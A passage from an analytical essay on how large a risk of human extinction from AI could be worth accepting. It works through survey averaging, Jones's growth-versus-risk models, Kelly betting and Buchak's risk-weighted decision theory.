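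On that reasoning, the most quoted survey figure, the median of 5 per cent, is the wrong one to put into the formula. A person who gave equal weight to each of the 1,321 researchers in the first row of the table would use their mean of 16.2 per cent, and would need a good future worth 1.19 rather than 1.05. However, not all of the researchers deserve equal weight, and a few unusually worried respondents may have inflated the mean.

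### How 19 per cent became 1.6

A much-discussed argument for a low estimate depends on the choice of average. Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) starts from a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which six steps must all happen before AI causes a catastrophe. For example, people must have strong incentives to build powerful systems, and safe systems must be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each step, given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers gives 18.7 per cent. When asked for the overall risk directly, the same people gave an average of 23.2 per cent.

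Bates then had a computer choose one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six answers, and repeat the process 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3 per cent, and about one in twenty was 50 per cent or more.

Low answers have this effect because high ones cannot make up for them. Four steps at 60 per cent and a fifth at 10 per cent give a risk of about 1.3 per cent, and even a final step at 100 per cent does not raise it. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3 per cent, and gave 1.6 per cent, the geometric mean of the simulated odds, as the best single estimate.

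Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Suppose God tossed a coin and made ten billion civilisations if it came up heads and none if it came up tails. The average is five billion, but finding none would not be surprising, because the coin had an even chance of coming up tails.

In the online discussion of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, several readers objected that the 1.6 per cent cannot be the probability of catastrophe. Bates's results include a 7.6 per cent chance of a world where the risk is above 35 per cent. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 per cent, to the overall probability. The arithmetic mean of all the simulated risks is 9.65 per cent.

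One reader illustrated the difference between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds with a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. The arithmetic mean is 25 per cent, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9 per cent, and anyone who relied on it would turn down a good bet.

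Uncertainty about the six steps does not lower the arithmetic mean. When a computer draws an answer for each step independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from random error, however widely the answers vary. The 18.7 per cent figure was higher than 9.65 per cent only because, as another reader noticed, Bates had averaged the answers for each step using the geometric mean of odds. That method gives a higher figure than the arithmetic mean when most of the answers are high.

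Drawing the answer for each step independently creates a separate problem, since it mixes answers from people who disagree. If half the respondents give both steps of a two-step model 10 per cent and the other half give both 90 per cent, their overall estimates are 1 per cent and 81 per cent, with a mean of 41 per cent. Independent draws lower that mean to 25 per cent. Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters".

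Another objection from critics of the essay is that the result depends heavily on the form of the model. A chain in which every step must go wrong tends to produce a low risk. If humanity's survival instead required six things to go right, each with a 60 per cent chance, the same arithmetic would put the risk at about 95 per cent. The critics did not claim that this alternative model was any better. Bates replied that Carlsmith's was the only suitable model with explicit numbers that he had found, and that uncertainty about the model's structure needed an essay of its own.

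Bates partly conceded the point about averages. He weakly preferred the geometric mean but cared more about the distribution, and illustrated this with the risk of fire in a new house. The estate agent says the annual risk is 10 per cent. Then a builder explains that it is 50 per cent if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1 per cent if he didn't. An owner who knows this should find out who did the wiring before deciding whether to sell.

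The advice is sound for the house, because the owner can find out who did the wiring. Bates's simulated worlds are different, because a world with a 1 per cent risk may combine one respondent's opinion about incentives with another's opinion about whether people could contain a misbehaving AI. There may be no fact about AI from which anyone could work out that they were living in that world.

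## How good would the good outcome have to be?

Using the break-even formula, 1 − *S*/*U*, requires both a probability of extinction and a value for the good future compared with today's path. So far, that value has been an invented 3 or 1.25. Economists have tried to estimate it from how much people care about extra money and how much they will pay to stay alive, as revealed by their choices in ordinary life.

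The best-known attempt to answer this is by Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He asks how large a risk of extinction is worth taking for much faster growth. According to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from his own institute, he cautions that none of his results are predictions or recommendations. They show which assumptions raise or lower the acceptable risk, in some cases by a very large amount.

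### Running AI until life is too valuable to risk

Suppose that society can switch on an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone, and can switch it off again whenever it likes. Jones's simpler model uses these symbols:

- *g* is the yearly growth in consumption per person while the AI runs.
- *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction while it runs.
- *T* is the number of years for which it runs.
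- *c* is consumption per person, with the average American's consumption today set at 1.
- *u*(*c*) is the utility of living for a year at that level of consumption. Being dead has a utility of 0.

After *T* years consumption has grown to e^(*gT*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−*δT*). To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The best *T* is the one that maximises

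e^(−*δT*) × *u*(e^(*gT*))

One more year of AI raises everyone's consumption by *g*, and it brings a chance *δ* of losing everything that life has to offer. It is worth having as long as

*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/*δ*, where *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*)

Here *u*′(*c*) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Dividing the utility of a year of life by *u*′(*c*) converts it into money, and dividing that by *c* gives *v*, the value of a year of life measured in years' worth of consumption. The number of people and the weight given to the future don't appear in the rule, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

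Jones bases the starting value of *v* on evidence about how much people would pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying values their life, in the economists' sense, at $10 million, a typical American figure. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, that is $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly 6 years of consumption.

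If AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, then *g*/*δ* is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 years' consumption today, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on the *curvature of utility*, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If someone consumes twice as much as you do, an extra pound is worth half as much to them as to you when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2 and an eighth as much when γ is 3. When γ is 1, utility is *logarithmic* and *v*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold (ln *c* = 4). When γ is 2, *v*(*c*) = 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent.

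| Curvature (γ) | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, a year of life is worth 6 today and 10 after 55-fold growth. A two-in-three chance of 10 is worth about 6.7, which is more than a certain 6, so the calculation favors accepting a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. Jones himself was surprised by this result, and the risk still seems far too high for 55-fold growth. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

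If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/*δ* falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whatever the curvature. The dividing line is a yearly risk of about 1.7 per cent. Jones says he made up both the 1 and the 2, and experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than a factor of two. With logarithmic utility, then, a government can't use the simple model to decide whether to run AI for 40 years or not at all.

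### What wealth alone could justify

The same utility functions can also be used in reverse, to calculate how many times today's consumption the good future would have to provide to offset a given one-off risk of extinction. The calculation assumes that consumption jumps to its new level immediately if humanity builds the AI and survives, and stays at today's level if nobody builds it.

| Risk of extinction | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
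|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3 | No amount is enough |
| 20% | 4.5 | 16 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |
| One in three | 20 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

"No amount is enough" appears because utility is bounded whenever γ is above 1, so no amount of wealth can raise it past a certain level. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 6 today and can never be worth more than 7, but offsetting a 20 per cent risk would require a value of 7.5.

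When the risk of extinction is low, a rise in consumption of about 50 per cent is enough to offset it, and the curvature of the utility function hardly matters. At the 20 per cent risk that Musk used to give, the answer depends on whether further wealth makes life much better for people who are already rich.

Jones's richer model adds what the table leaves out. The risk now comes once, when society adopts AI, so *δ* stands for the total chance that everyone dies rather than a yearly one. Consumption grows over time, and it grows without AI too, by 2 per cent a year. One person in a hundred dies each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100, and Jones discounts the future by a further 1 per cent a year. Adopting AI is worthwhile if the risk is below

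*δ*\* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

This is the break-even formula again, with *S* and *U* worked out from consumption and lifespans.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

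"Infinite consumption" stands for an immediate *singularity*, a runaway acceleration of growth. With a γ of 2, even that justifies a risk of only 7.1 per cent. Going straight to the ceiling on utility raises it from 6 to 7, a gain of one seventh of the new total. But ordinary growth would have moved people towards the ceiling anyway, which closes half of the gap once the future is discounted. That leaves half of a seventh, or 7.1 per cent. With a γ of 3, the gain is a thirteenth and ordinary growth closes two thirds of the gap, leaving 2.6 per cent.

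Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10 per cent a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true when γ is 2 or 3, but badly wrong under logarithmic utility, where infinite consumption has infinite value and so justifies any risk short of certain extinction. He prefers a γ above 1 partly because he finds this implication unappealing.

He gives no results for values of γ between 1.01 and 2, although much of the argument is about values in that range. With a γ of 1.5, his formula gives a highest acceptable risk of about 10 per cent for fast growth and 17 per cent for infinite consumption. So if AI brings only wealth, Musk's 10 to 20 per cent is roughly the range in which the choice between reasonable values of γ determines whether the risk is acceptable.

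### Why longer lives change the answer

An AI that could multiply growth by five could probably also find cures for cancer and heart disease, so Jones considers what would happen if it also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. With a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for fast growth rises from 4.9 to 29 per cent.

His explanation is that longer lives are "in the same units" as the lives that extinction would take. A tenth sports car adds little for someone who has nine, but a year of life at the age of 150 is worth as much in the model as a year at 50. Halving the death rate means that the future loses value at 1.5 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, which makes it a third more valuable. That gain is enough by itself to justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction, which is why the figures for γ = 2 and γ = 3 are so close.

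Musk's bet can be justified by less than a doubling of life expectancy. If γ is 2 and AI makes consumption infinite, life expectancy has to rise from 100 years to about 107 to justify a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and to about 138 to justify a 20 per cent risk. The strongest economic case for accepting high risk therefore rests on medicine rather than abundance.

Jones's comparison, however, assumes that without AI consumption would keep growing but medicine would not improve, so 1 per cent of people would die every year forever. If ordinary research would instead halve the death rate a century from now, the acceptable risk, with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, would fall from 30 per cent to 27 per cent. The drop is small because a planner who discounts at these rates gives little weight to what happens after a hundred years.

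### Caring more about the future

If AI does nothing for lifespans, people who care about distant generations are the most cautious. As the discount rate falls, extinction destroys more value, while a leap to the ceiling only brings forward wealth that later generations would have had anyway. In Jones's example with less discounting, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when γ is 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent when γ is 3. With no discounting, it falls to zero.

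If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk goes the other way and jumps to 91 per cent.

The answer depends on the rate at which we discount the value of the future. Pure impatience and deaths raise this rate, while births lower it. Jones picks numbers that make it 0.55 per cent a year without AI and 0.05 per cent with it. Dividing the rate by eleven makes the future worth about eleven times as much, so even a one-in-eleven chance of that future is about as good as today's path.

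The 91 per cent deserves little weight. With a constant birth rate, fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever, and most of the extra value comes from additional people rather than longer lives. Jones offers a second example that doesn't depend on this growth. If the same number of people are born every year, doubling their lifespan doubles the population but doesn't keep it growing, and a planner who doesn't discount should accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. But both examples assume that medicine wouldn't progress without AI, and that assumption matters much more here than it did before. If ordinary research would halve the death rate in a hundred years, the 91 per cent falls to about 39. In the second example, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because a century's delay is negligible compared with an endless future.

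Both also depend on an *impersonal view*, on which the lives of all possible future people count. Someone who cares only about people alive today can accept Jones's original 30 per cent, which does not depend on future births, but not the figures for low discounting.

The value placed on additional people can change the acceptable risk of extinction even when discounting stays the same. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) assumes that AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If every additional person counts fully, the acceptable risk rises from about 30 per cent to 52 per cent. If additional people count for less as the population grows, it is 36 per cent under one formula and 8 per cent under another in which their value falls faster. When every person counts fully, fast enough population growth would justify accepting a near-certain risk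 of extinction, and a society that kept taking such risks would eventually die out.

### Where life stops being worth living

Putting death at 0 is harmless in itself, but the risk worth taking depends on how far above death Jones places life today. He sets that distance by assuming that a year of life is worth 6 years' consumption. If it were worth 12, a singularity would justify a risk of 3.8 per cent rather than 7.1 per cent when γ is 2.

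*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows how much can depend on this distance. In its baseline, an AI takes over decisions from humans and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3 per cent. The highest one-off extinction risk worth taking is then 0.28 per cent, compared with 45 per cent under logarithmic utility (γ = 1). Growiec and Prettner regard a γ above 1 as realistic, so they conclude that a planner acting for humanity would probably avoid such an AI unless it were almost completely safe.

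Growiec and Prettner's figure is so much lower than Jones's because they don't value a year of life at 6 years' consumption. Curvature can't explain the gap, because Jones gets 4.9 per cent with a γ of 2, which should make people more cautious. Growiec and Prettner set utility to 0 at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. For someone who spends $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. On this scale people already have 99.5 per cent of all the utility that consumption could ever give them, so AI can add almost nothing. A year of life comes out at about 430 years' consumption, or $17 million for the same person, and nobody spends on safety as though that were true. Keeping their growth rates, discount rate and curvature but valuing a year of life at 6 years' consumption raises the acceptable risk from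 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent.

Jones's functions have the opposite fault. They fit the average American, but with a γ of 2 they imply that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh as much, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people consume less than that and plainly want to go on living.

So neither version fits both rich and poor people. Jones's is the better guide for people at or above American living standards, because it at least starts from how such people act when they face a risk of death. It is much less reliable for everyone else. Jones points out that poorer people should be keener on the gamble, since extra consumption benefits them more. By his formula, someone with half the average American's consumption and a γ of 2 values a year of life at only 2.5 times what they consume in a year, and in the simpler model would switch on the AI even at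 a 2 per cent yearly risk.

### Can ordinary choices reveal the curvature?

Economists estimate γ from decisions such as how much to save and how to spread spending over time. Growiec and Prettner cite several such estimates in support of a value above 1, but they warn that nobody knows whether a person's willingness to postpone spending is any guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction. In the standard utility function, γ represents attitudes to both risk and time. They suggest that a more general function that separates the two would allow a better analysis.

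Another problem is that people's saving is evidence about γ only at levels of consumption not too far from their own. Someone whose γ is 2 up to ten times today's consumption, and 1 beyond that, would make the same everyday decisions as someone whose γ is always 2. Yet the first person's utility has no ceiling, so by Jones's reasoning they should accept almost any risk for infinite consumption. The ceiling that keeps the acceptable risk down to 7.1 per cent comes from applying a convenient formula far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

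Still, there is a reason for the ceiling. It is hard to describe a life so rich in goods and services that a sane person would accept a 90 per cent chance of death to get it. If such a life exists, it probably differs from ours in what people can experience, understand or become, and a model that measures everything by consumption can't represent those differences.

### Is extinction no worse than many separate deaths?

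Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Each individual's risk of dying is the same in both cases. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are not equally bad, and that the acceptable risks would be lower if they are right.

The case for longer lives depends on this equivalence, because it accepts a higher chance of losing everybody at once in exchange for fewer ordinary deaths. If extinction is twice as great a loss as the model assumes, then with a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.7 per cent without longer lives, and from 30 to 18 per cent with them. The medical argument is then weaker, but longer lives still raise the acceptable risk.

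In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), Growiec and Prettner suggest that people may tolerate a risk to their own lives more readily than humanity should tolerate a risk of extinction, because reproduction makes up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone. They then model the two risks separately. Economists often justify discounting the future by the chance of not being there to enjoy it, and either risk leads to the same discounting formula. The paradox is that people who acknowledge the chance of extinction then have less reason to prevent it, because they give less weight to the future they would be saving.

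Discounting also produces an odd result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. With the baseline numbers, a planner should accept an AI that is certain to wipe out humanity, provided that extinction is at least 196 years away, because at a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28 per cent of the future's value. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a public lecture, criticises discounting lives in this way. It points out that at a discount rate of 5 per cent, Christopher Columbus would be worth more than all 8 billion people alive today.

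Growiec and Prettner find that their baseline planner should never build the AI if the danger instead grows with consumption and nobody acts to contain it. Jones's one-off gamble leaves out this growing danger, since anyone who survives the first day is safe for good.

### Changing the alternatives

In the simpler model, society grows only when it runs AI. A follow-up essay, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, assumes 2 per cent growth when the AI is off, so AI adds 8 percentage points of growth rather than 10. With γ close to 1, the best length of run falls from 37 years to 15 in one case, and in another AI is no longer worth switching on. The one-in-three result therefore depended partly on comparing AI with no growth.

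Jones also assumes that stagnation is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that some dangerous technologies already exist, and that further development can lower the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. In an earlier version of the paper, they add that faster progress means less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose today's path carried an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent a century. If AI removed that risk entirely, the acceptable risk from AI, for infinite consumption with a γ of 2, would rise from 7.1 to about 12 per cent. A risk that AI did not reduce would hardly change the result. Growiec and Prettner think that background risks are far smaller than the risk from AI, and that AI could make them worse by helping people design pathogens or by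 escalating a nuclear crisis.

Jones's models also treat the risk from AI as fixed. He mentions that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk, and he later studied what such research is worth in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a single AI laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safe. The laboratory's safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger from every later system.

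At full speed the laboratory runs a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The risk falls to 8 per cent if the laboratory does its safety research first and then repeats the original path of development. It can catch up on the research because its computing power quadruples every year. After a year's delay, an eighth of its computers can do the work that half would have done before. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services. The 8 per cent figure depends on safety research being productive enough, which nobody has measured, but the difference between the two risks shows how misleading a single *p* can be. For a γ of 2, Jones's figures would not support a 75 per cent risk, with or without longer lives, unless the planner hardly discounts the future. A risk of 8 per cent is slightly too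 high for infinite wealth alone, but well within the limit if people also live to 200.

### When no single planner decides

All of these acceptable risks apply to a single decision maker who counts everybody's gains and losses. Newer models replace that decision maker with competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching their goal has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the risk.

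*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares two rivals with a planner who counts the harm of ruin to both. A rival has the strongest incentive to hurry when it worries most about extinction and trusts the other's precautions least. The problem can also arise without a race to be first. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), ordinary investors each treat the common danger as fixed because one investor's money hardly affects it. Together they build too much, and a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would leave people better off.

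An AI company that goes ahead at a 20 per cent risk of extinction therefore hasn't shown that, for humanity or even for its own shareholders, the good outcome would be worth 1.25 times as much as today's path.

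## Should a wide spread of outcomes count against a bet in itself?

Suppose a single planner did decide for everyone, and could either continue on today's path or accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction for an 80 per cent chance of a future worth 1.25 times as much. By the break-even formula, the two options are equally good. Many people feel that the gamble's wide spread of outcomes is a further reason to refuse it. An orthodox decision theorist would reply that they probably already took the spread into account when they valued the outcomes.

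### Counting the spread twice

On von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person's utilities come from the gambles they would accept. Suppose a woman would accept a risk of extinction of up to 20 per cent to get the good future. If extinction has a utility of 0 and today's path has a utility of 1, her utility for the good future is 1.25, because at 20 per cent the bet has the same expected utility as today's path (0.8 × 1.25 = 1).

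A critic notes that the outcomes of this bet have a standard deviation of 0.5 and subtracts half of that as a penalty for spread. This lowers the bet's value to 0.75, well below that of today's path. But the penalty counts the woman's caution twice, because she already had the danger in mind when she named 20 per cent. If she had disliked it more, she would have named a lower figure, and her utility for the good future would have been lower too.

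Penalising a wide spread can also lead people to turn down a chance of improvement that carries no risk. If today's path, worth 1, gained a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 11, with no chance of anything worse than today, its average value would rise to 2 and its standard deviation to 3. The same penalty would then reduce its value to 0.5, so anyone who applied the penalty would prefer today's path without the extra chance.

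Spread in money differs from spread in utility. Most people would take £50,000 over a coin flip between £100,000 and nothing, and the orthodox explanation, as in Jones's model, is that each extra pound adds less utility than the last. But a coin flip between utilities of 0 and 14 is exactly as good as a certain 7, because utilities are defined so that a gamble is as good as its expected utility.

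A condition called *independence* rules out any further dislike of spread in the theory. Suppose someone prefers A to B. Independence requires them also to prefer a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities, whatever C is.

Suppose a government would rather stay on today's path than build advanced AI. It then learns that an asteroid has a one-in-ten chance of wiping everyone out before either policy takes effect. The policy matters only if the asteroid misses, and the government then faces the same choice as before, so the asteroid seems to give it no reason to change its mind. Someone who dislikes spread for its own sake can't always reason this way, because the asteroid turns today's path from a certainty into a gamble, while building AI was already a gamble.

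### Double or nothing with the world

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became notorious for ignoring the spread of outcomes altogether. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried accepted the bet on the condition that the new Earth was in a separate universe, since humanity might have settled it anyway if it were in ours.

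Cowen suggested that Bankman-Fried would gamble the world into nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game with infinite expected winnings. Bankman-Fried replied, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence". In *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, Cowen (2024) relays that Judge Lewis Kaplan, when later sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, described him as willing to let a coin flip decide whether life on earth continued.

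If two Earths are twice as good as one, a single round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, or 2 per cent more than keeping the Earth we have. Put another way, the break-even risk for a doubling is 50 per cent, and the game's risk is 49. Ten rounds are worth

1.02^10 ≈ 1.22

which is a gain of 22 per cent. But the chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51^10, or about 0.12 per cent. The entire expected value comes from roughly one case in 840, in which there are 1,024 Earths.

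The player also has no good place to stop, because each extra round raises the expected value by 2 per cent. Any plan to stop after a set number of rounds is therefore worse than a plan to stop one round later, but a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

An expected-utility maximiser has to play only if two Earths have twice the utility of one. Bankman-Fried assumed this. When Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, someone who judges outcomes by their total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Someone who thinks the second Earth adds only 90 per cent as much utility as the first should refuse to play even once, because a round is worth 0.51 × 1.9 ≈ 0.97 to them, less than the 1 they already have.

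Bounded utility also ends the game, but it can do so late. If each Earth counts fully up to ten and further Earths add nothing, a player who has eight will stop, because a 51 per cent chance of ten is worse than a certain eight. But reaching eight takes three rounds, and the chance of losing everything along the way is 87 per cent. A player will turn down the first round only if they value the second Earth less than the first.

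### Staking 2 per cent

Gamblers have another answer to double-or-nothing, which is to bet less. In 1956 John Kelly worked out what fraction of their money a gambler should stake on each of a long series of favourable bets. Someone who stakes a fraction *f* at even money multiplies their wealth by 1 + *f* when they win and by 1 − *f* when they lose. If *p* is the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing, their wealth grows in the long run at an average rate of

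*p* ln(1 + *f*) + *q* ln(1 − *f*)

per round, which is highest when *f* = *p* − *q*. At 51 to 49, that means staking 2 per cent. A gambler who does so still has 82 per cent of their money after ten losses in a row, whereas a single loss ruins one who stakes everything. The price of this safety is a much lower average. Over ten rounds the careful gambler's expected gain is 0.4 per cent instead of 22.

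The blogger Scott Alexander has applied the *Kelly criterion* to civilisation. He thinks technology in general is a great bet, and that opponents of nuclear power did harm by blocking something that could fail only in limited ways. But a Kelly bettor never stakes everything, however good the odds, and he argues that people who pursue a technology that could destroy the world are staking everything.

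People disagree about whether Kelly's result counts against expected utility. *Kelly is just about logarithmic utility* defends the view that the rule suits people whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Someone who valued every extra pound as much as the last should stake everything on a favourable bet. A commenter on the essay recalls many people insisting, after FTX collapsed, that even such a person should refuse a bet with a 51 per cent chance of doubling their wealth and a 49 per cent chance of losing it all. The commenter calls this criticism invalid.

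The essay was a response to an earlier one, *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, which lists attractions of the Kelly rule that don't depend on anyone's utility. Kelly bettors get the highest long-run growth and reach a target level of wealth fastest, and no rival strategy beats theirs more than half the time. These claims are true, but they describe what typically happens to somebody who bets again and again. Showing that the typical result should matter more than the average takes a further argument. Even *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson’s objections to Kelly capital growth* (2015), in which the finance scholar William Ziemba defends Kelly betting against the economist's criticisms, describes it as maximising expected logarithmic utility.

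The rule is also far stricter about extinction than Alexander's conclusion requires. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor who treats extinction as losing all their money must refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it, whatever the prize. If today's path also carries any risk of extinction, both options score minus infinity and the rule can't rank them. Jones also used logarithmic utility but found a one-in-three risk of extinction worth taking, because he assigned extinction a utility only finitely lower than that of life today.

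The rule is most useful where people can split a bet into small ones. A company can test weak systems before it builds strong ones, and change course when a test goes badly. An expected-utility maximiser would usually want to do the same. But a bet on a system that will either kill everyone or kill no one can't be split, because nobody can stake only 2 per cent of humanity on it.

### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

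A more serious challenge to the orthodox theory comes from an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Two people each prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin flip between two cups and none. One of them can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy the second cup just as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. An expected-utility theorist has to explain both preferences by saying that the second cup adds less utility than the first, which seems false for the person who would enjoy both cups equally.

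A result by the economist Matthew Rabin supports the same conclusion. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If they maximise expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Few people who refuse the small bet would refuse the large one, so the curvature of utility can't fully explain ordinary caution.

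The classic case comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In 1953 he described two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 10% chance of $5 million | 11% chance of $1 million |
| Second choice | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing | $1 million for certain |

Most people pick A in the first choice and B in the second, but no set of utilities allows both. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, picking A in the first choice means that 10 per cent of the utility of $5 million exceeds 11 per cent of the utility of $1 million, and picking B in the second means the reverse. The second choice only adds an 89 per cent chance of $1 million to both options, and under independence something that both options share can't affect which is better.

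Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* sets out three responses: call these people irrational, give up expected utility, or describe the outcomes more fully. A fuller description would include the regret of someone who passes up a guaranteed million and ends up with nothing, which makes that outcome worse than simply having nothing. Nobody would be left to regret extinction, but someone might still think it worse for humanity to destroy itself than to be destroyed by an asteroid, and could value the two outcomes differently without giving up expected utility.

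The philosopher Lara Buchak replaces expected utility with a theory that takes account of a person's attitude to risk as well as utilities and probabilities (Buchak 2017, *Precis of Risk and Rationality*). The theory values a gamble by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each successive improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious person's weights are lower than the chances. For example, they might square each chance.

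In the bet on AI the worst outcome is extinction, at 0, and the only improvement is the good future. A person who squares the chances gives an 80 per cent chance a weight of 0.8² = 0.64, so building is worth 0.64*U*. To match a certain 1, the good future must be worth 1/0.64, or about 1.56, compared with 1.25 on the standard theory. The break-even risk falls as well:

| Value of the good future | Break-even risk, standard theory | Chances raised to the power 1.5 | Chances squared |
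|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 24% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 52% | 42% |

Even mild caution of this kind is enough reason to refuse Bankman-Fried's game, since raising the chances to the power of 1.03 makes the first round worth less than 1. Musk's bet is still worth taking under much stronger caution. Someone who squares the chances and thinks the good future is twice as good as today's path should still accept a 20 per cent risk of extinction.

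The case for caution also depends on today's path being safe. If that path carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, it would be worth 0.9² = 0.81, and the good future would need to be worth only 1.27 instead of 1.56. On the standard theory, the same change lowers the required value from 1.25 to 1.13. Background risk therefore matters more to the cautious, because it removes the certainty to which they give extra weight.

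Buchak's theory avoids the worst fault of the penalty for spread. Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* that, under this theory, improving any possible outcome always makes a gamble better, so nobody who follows it turns down a free chance of something good. Easwaran also extends the theory so that the worst outcome can take priority over everything else. Under *maximin*, the simplest rule of that kind, people choose the option with the best worst case. Maximin would be no help with AI if today's path could also end in extinction, because developing AI and staying on that path would have the same worst case.

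### The price of leaving the standard theory

The most discussed objection to Buchak's theory is that people who follow it may make plans they won't carry out. For example, a government that squares the chances and values the good future at 1.5 refuses to build at a 20 per cent risk, because 0.64 × 1.5 = 0.96, which is less than 1. Now suppose a rival project has an even chance of safely delivering the same good future next year, and the government has to plan what to do if that project fails.

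If the government plans to build in that case, the overall chance of the good future is 90 per cent and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, so the plan is worth 0.81 × 1.5 ≈ 1.22. If it plans not to build, humanity gets at least today's path and has an even chance of the good future, so the plan is worth 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 1.13. The government therefore plans to build. Then the rival project fails, and the government reconsiders and decides not to build.

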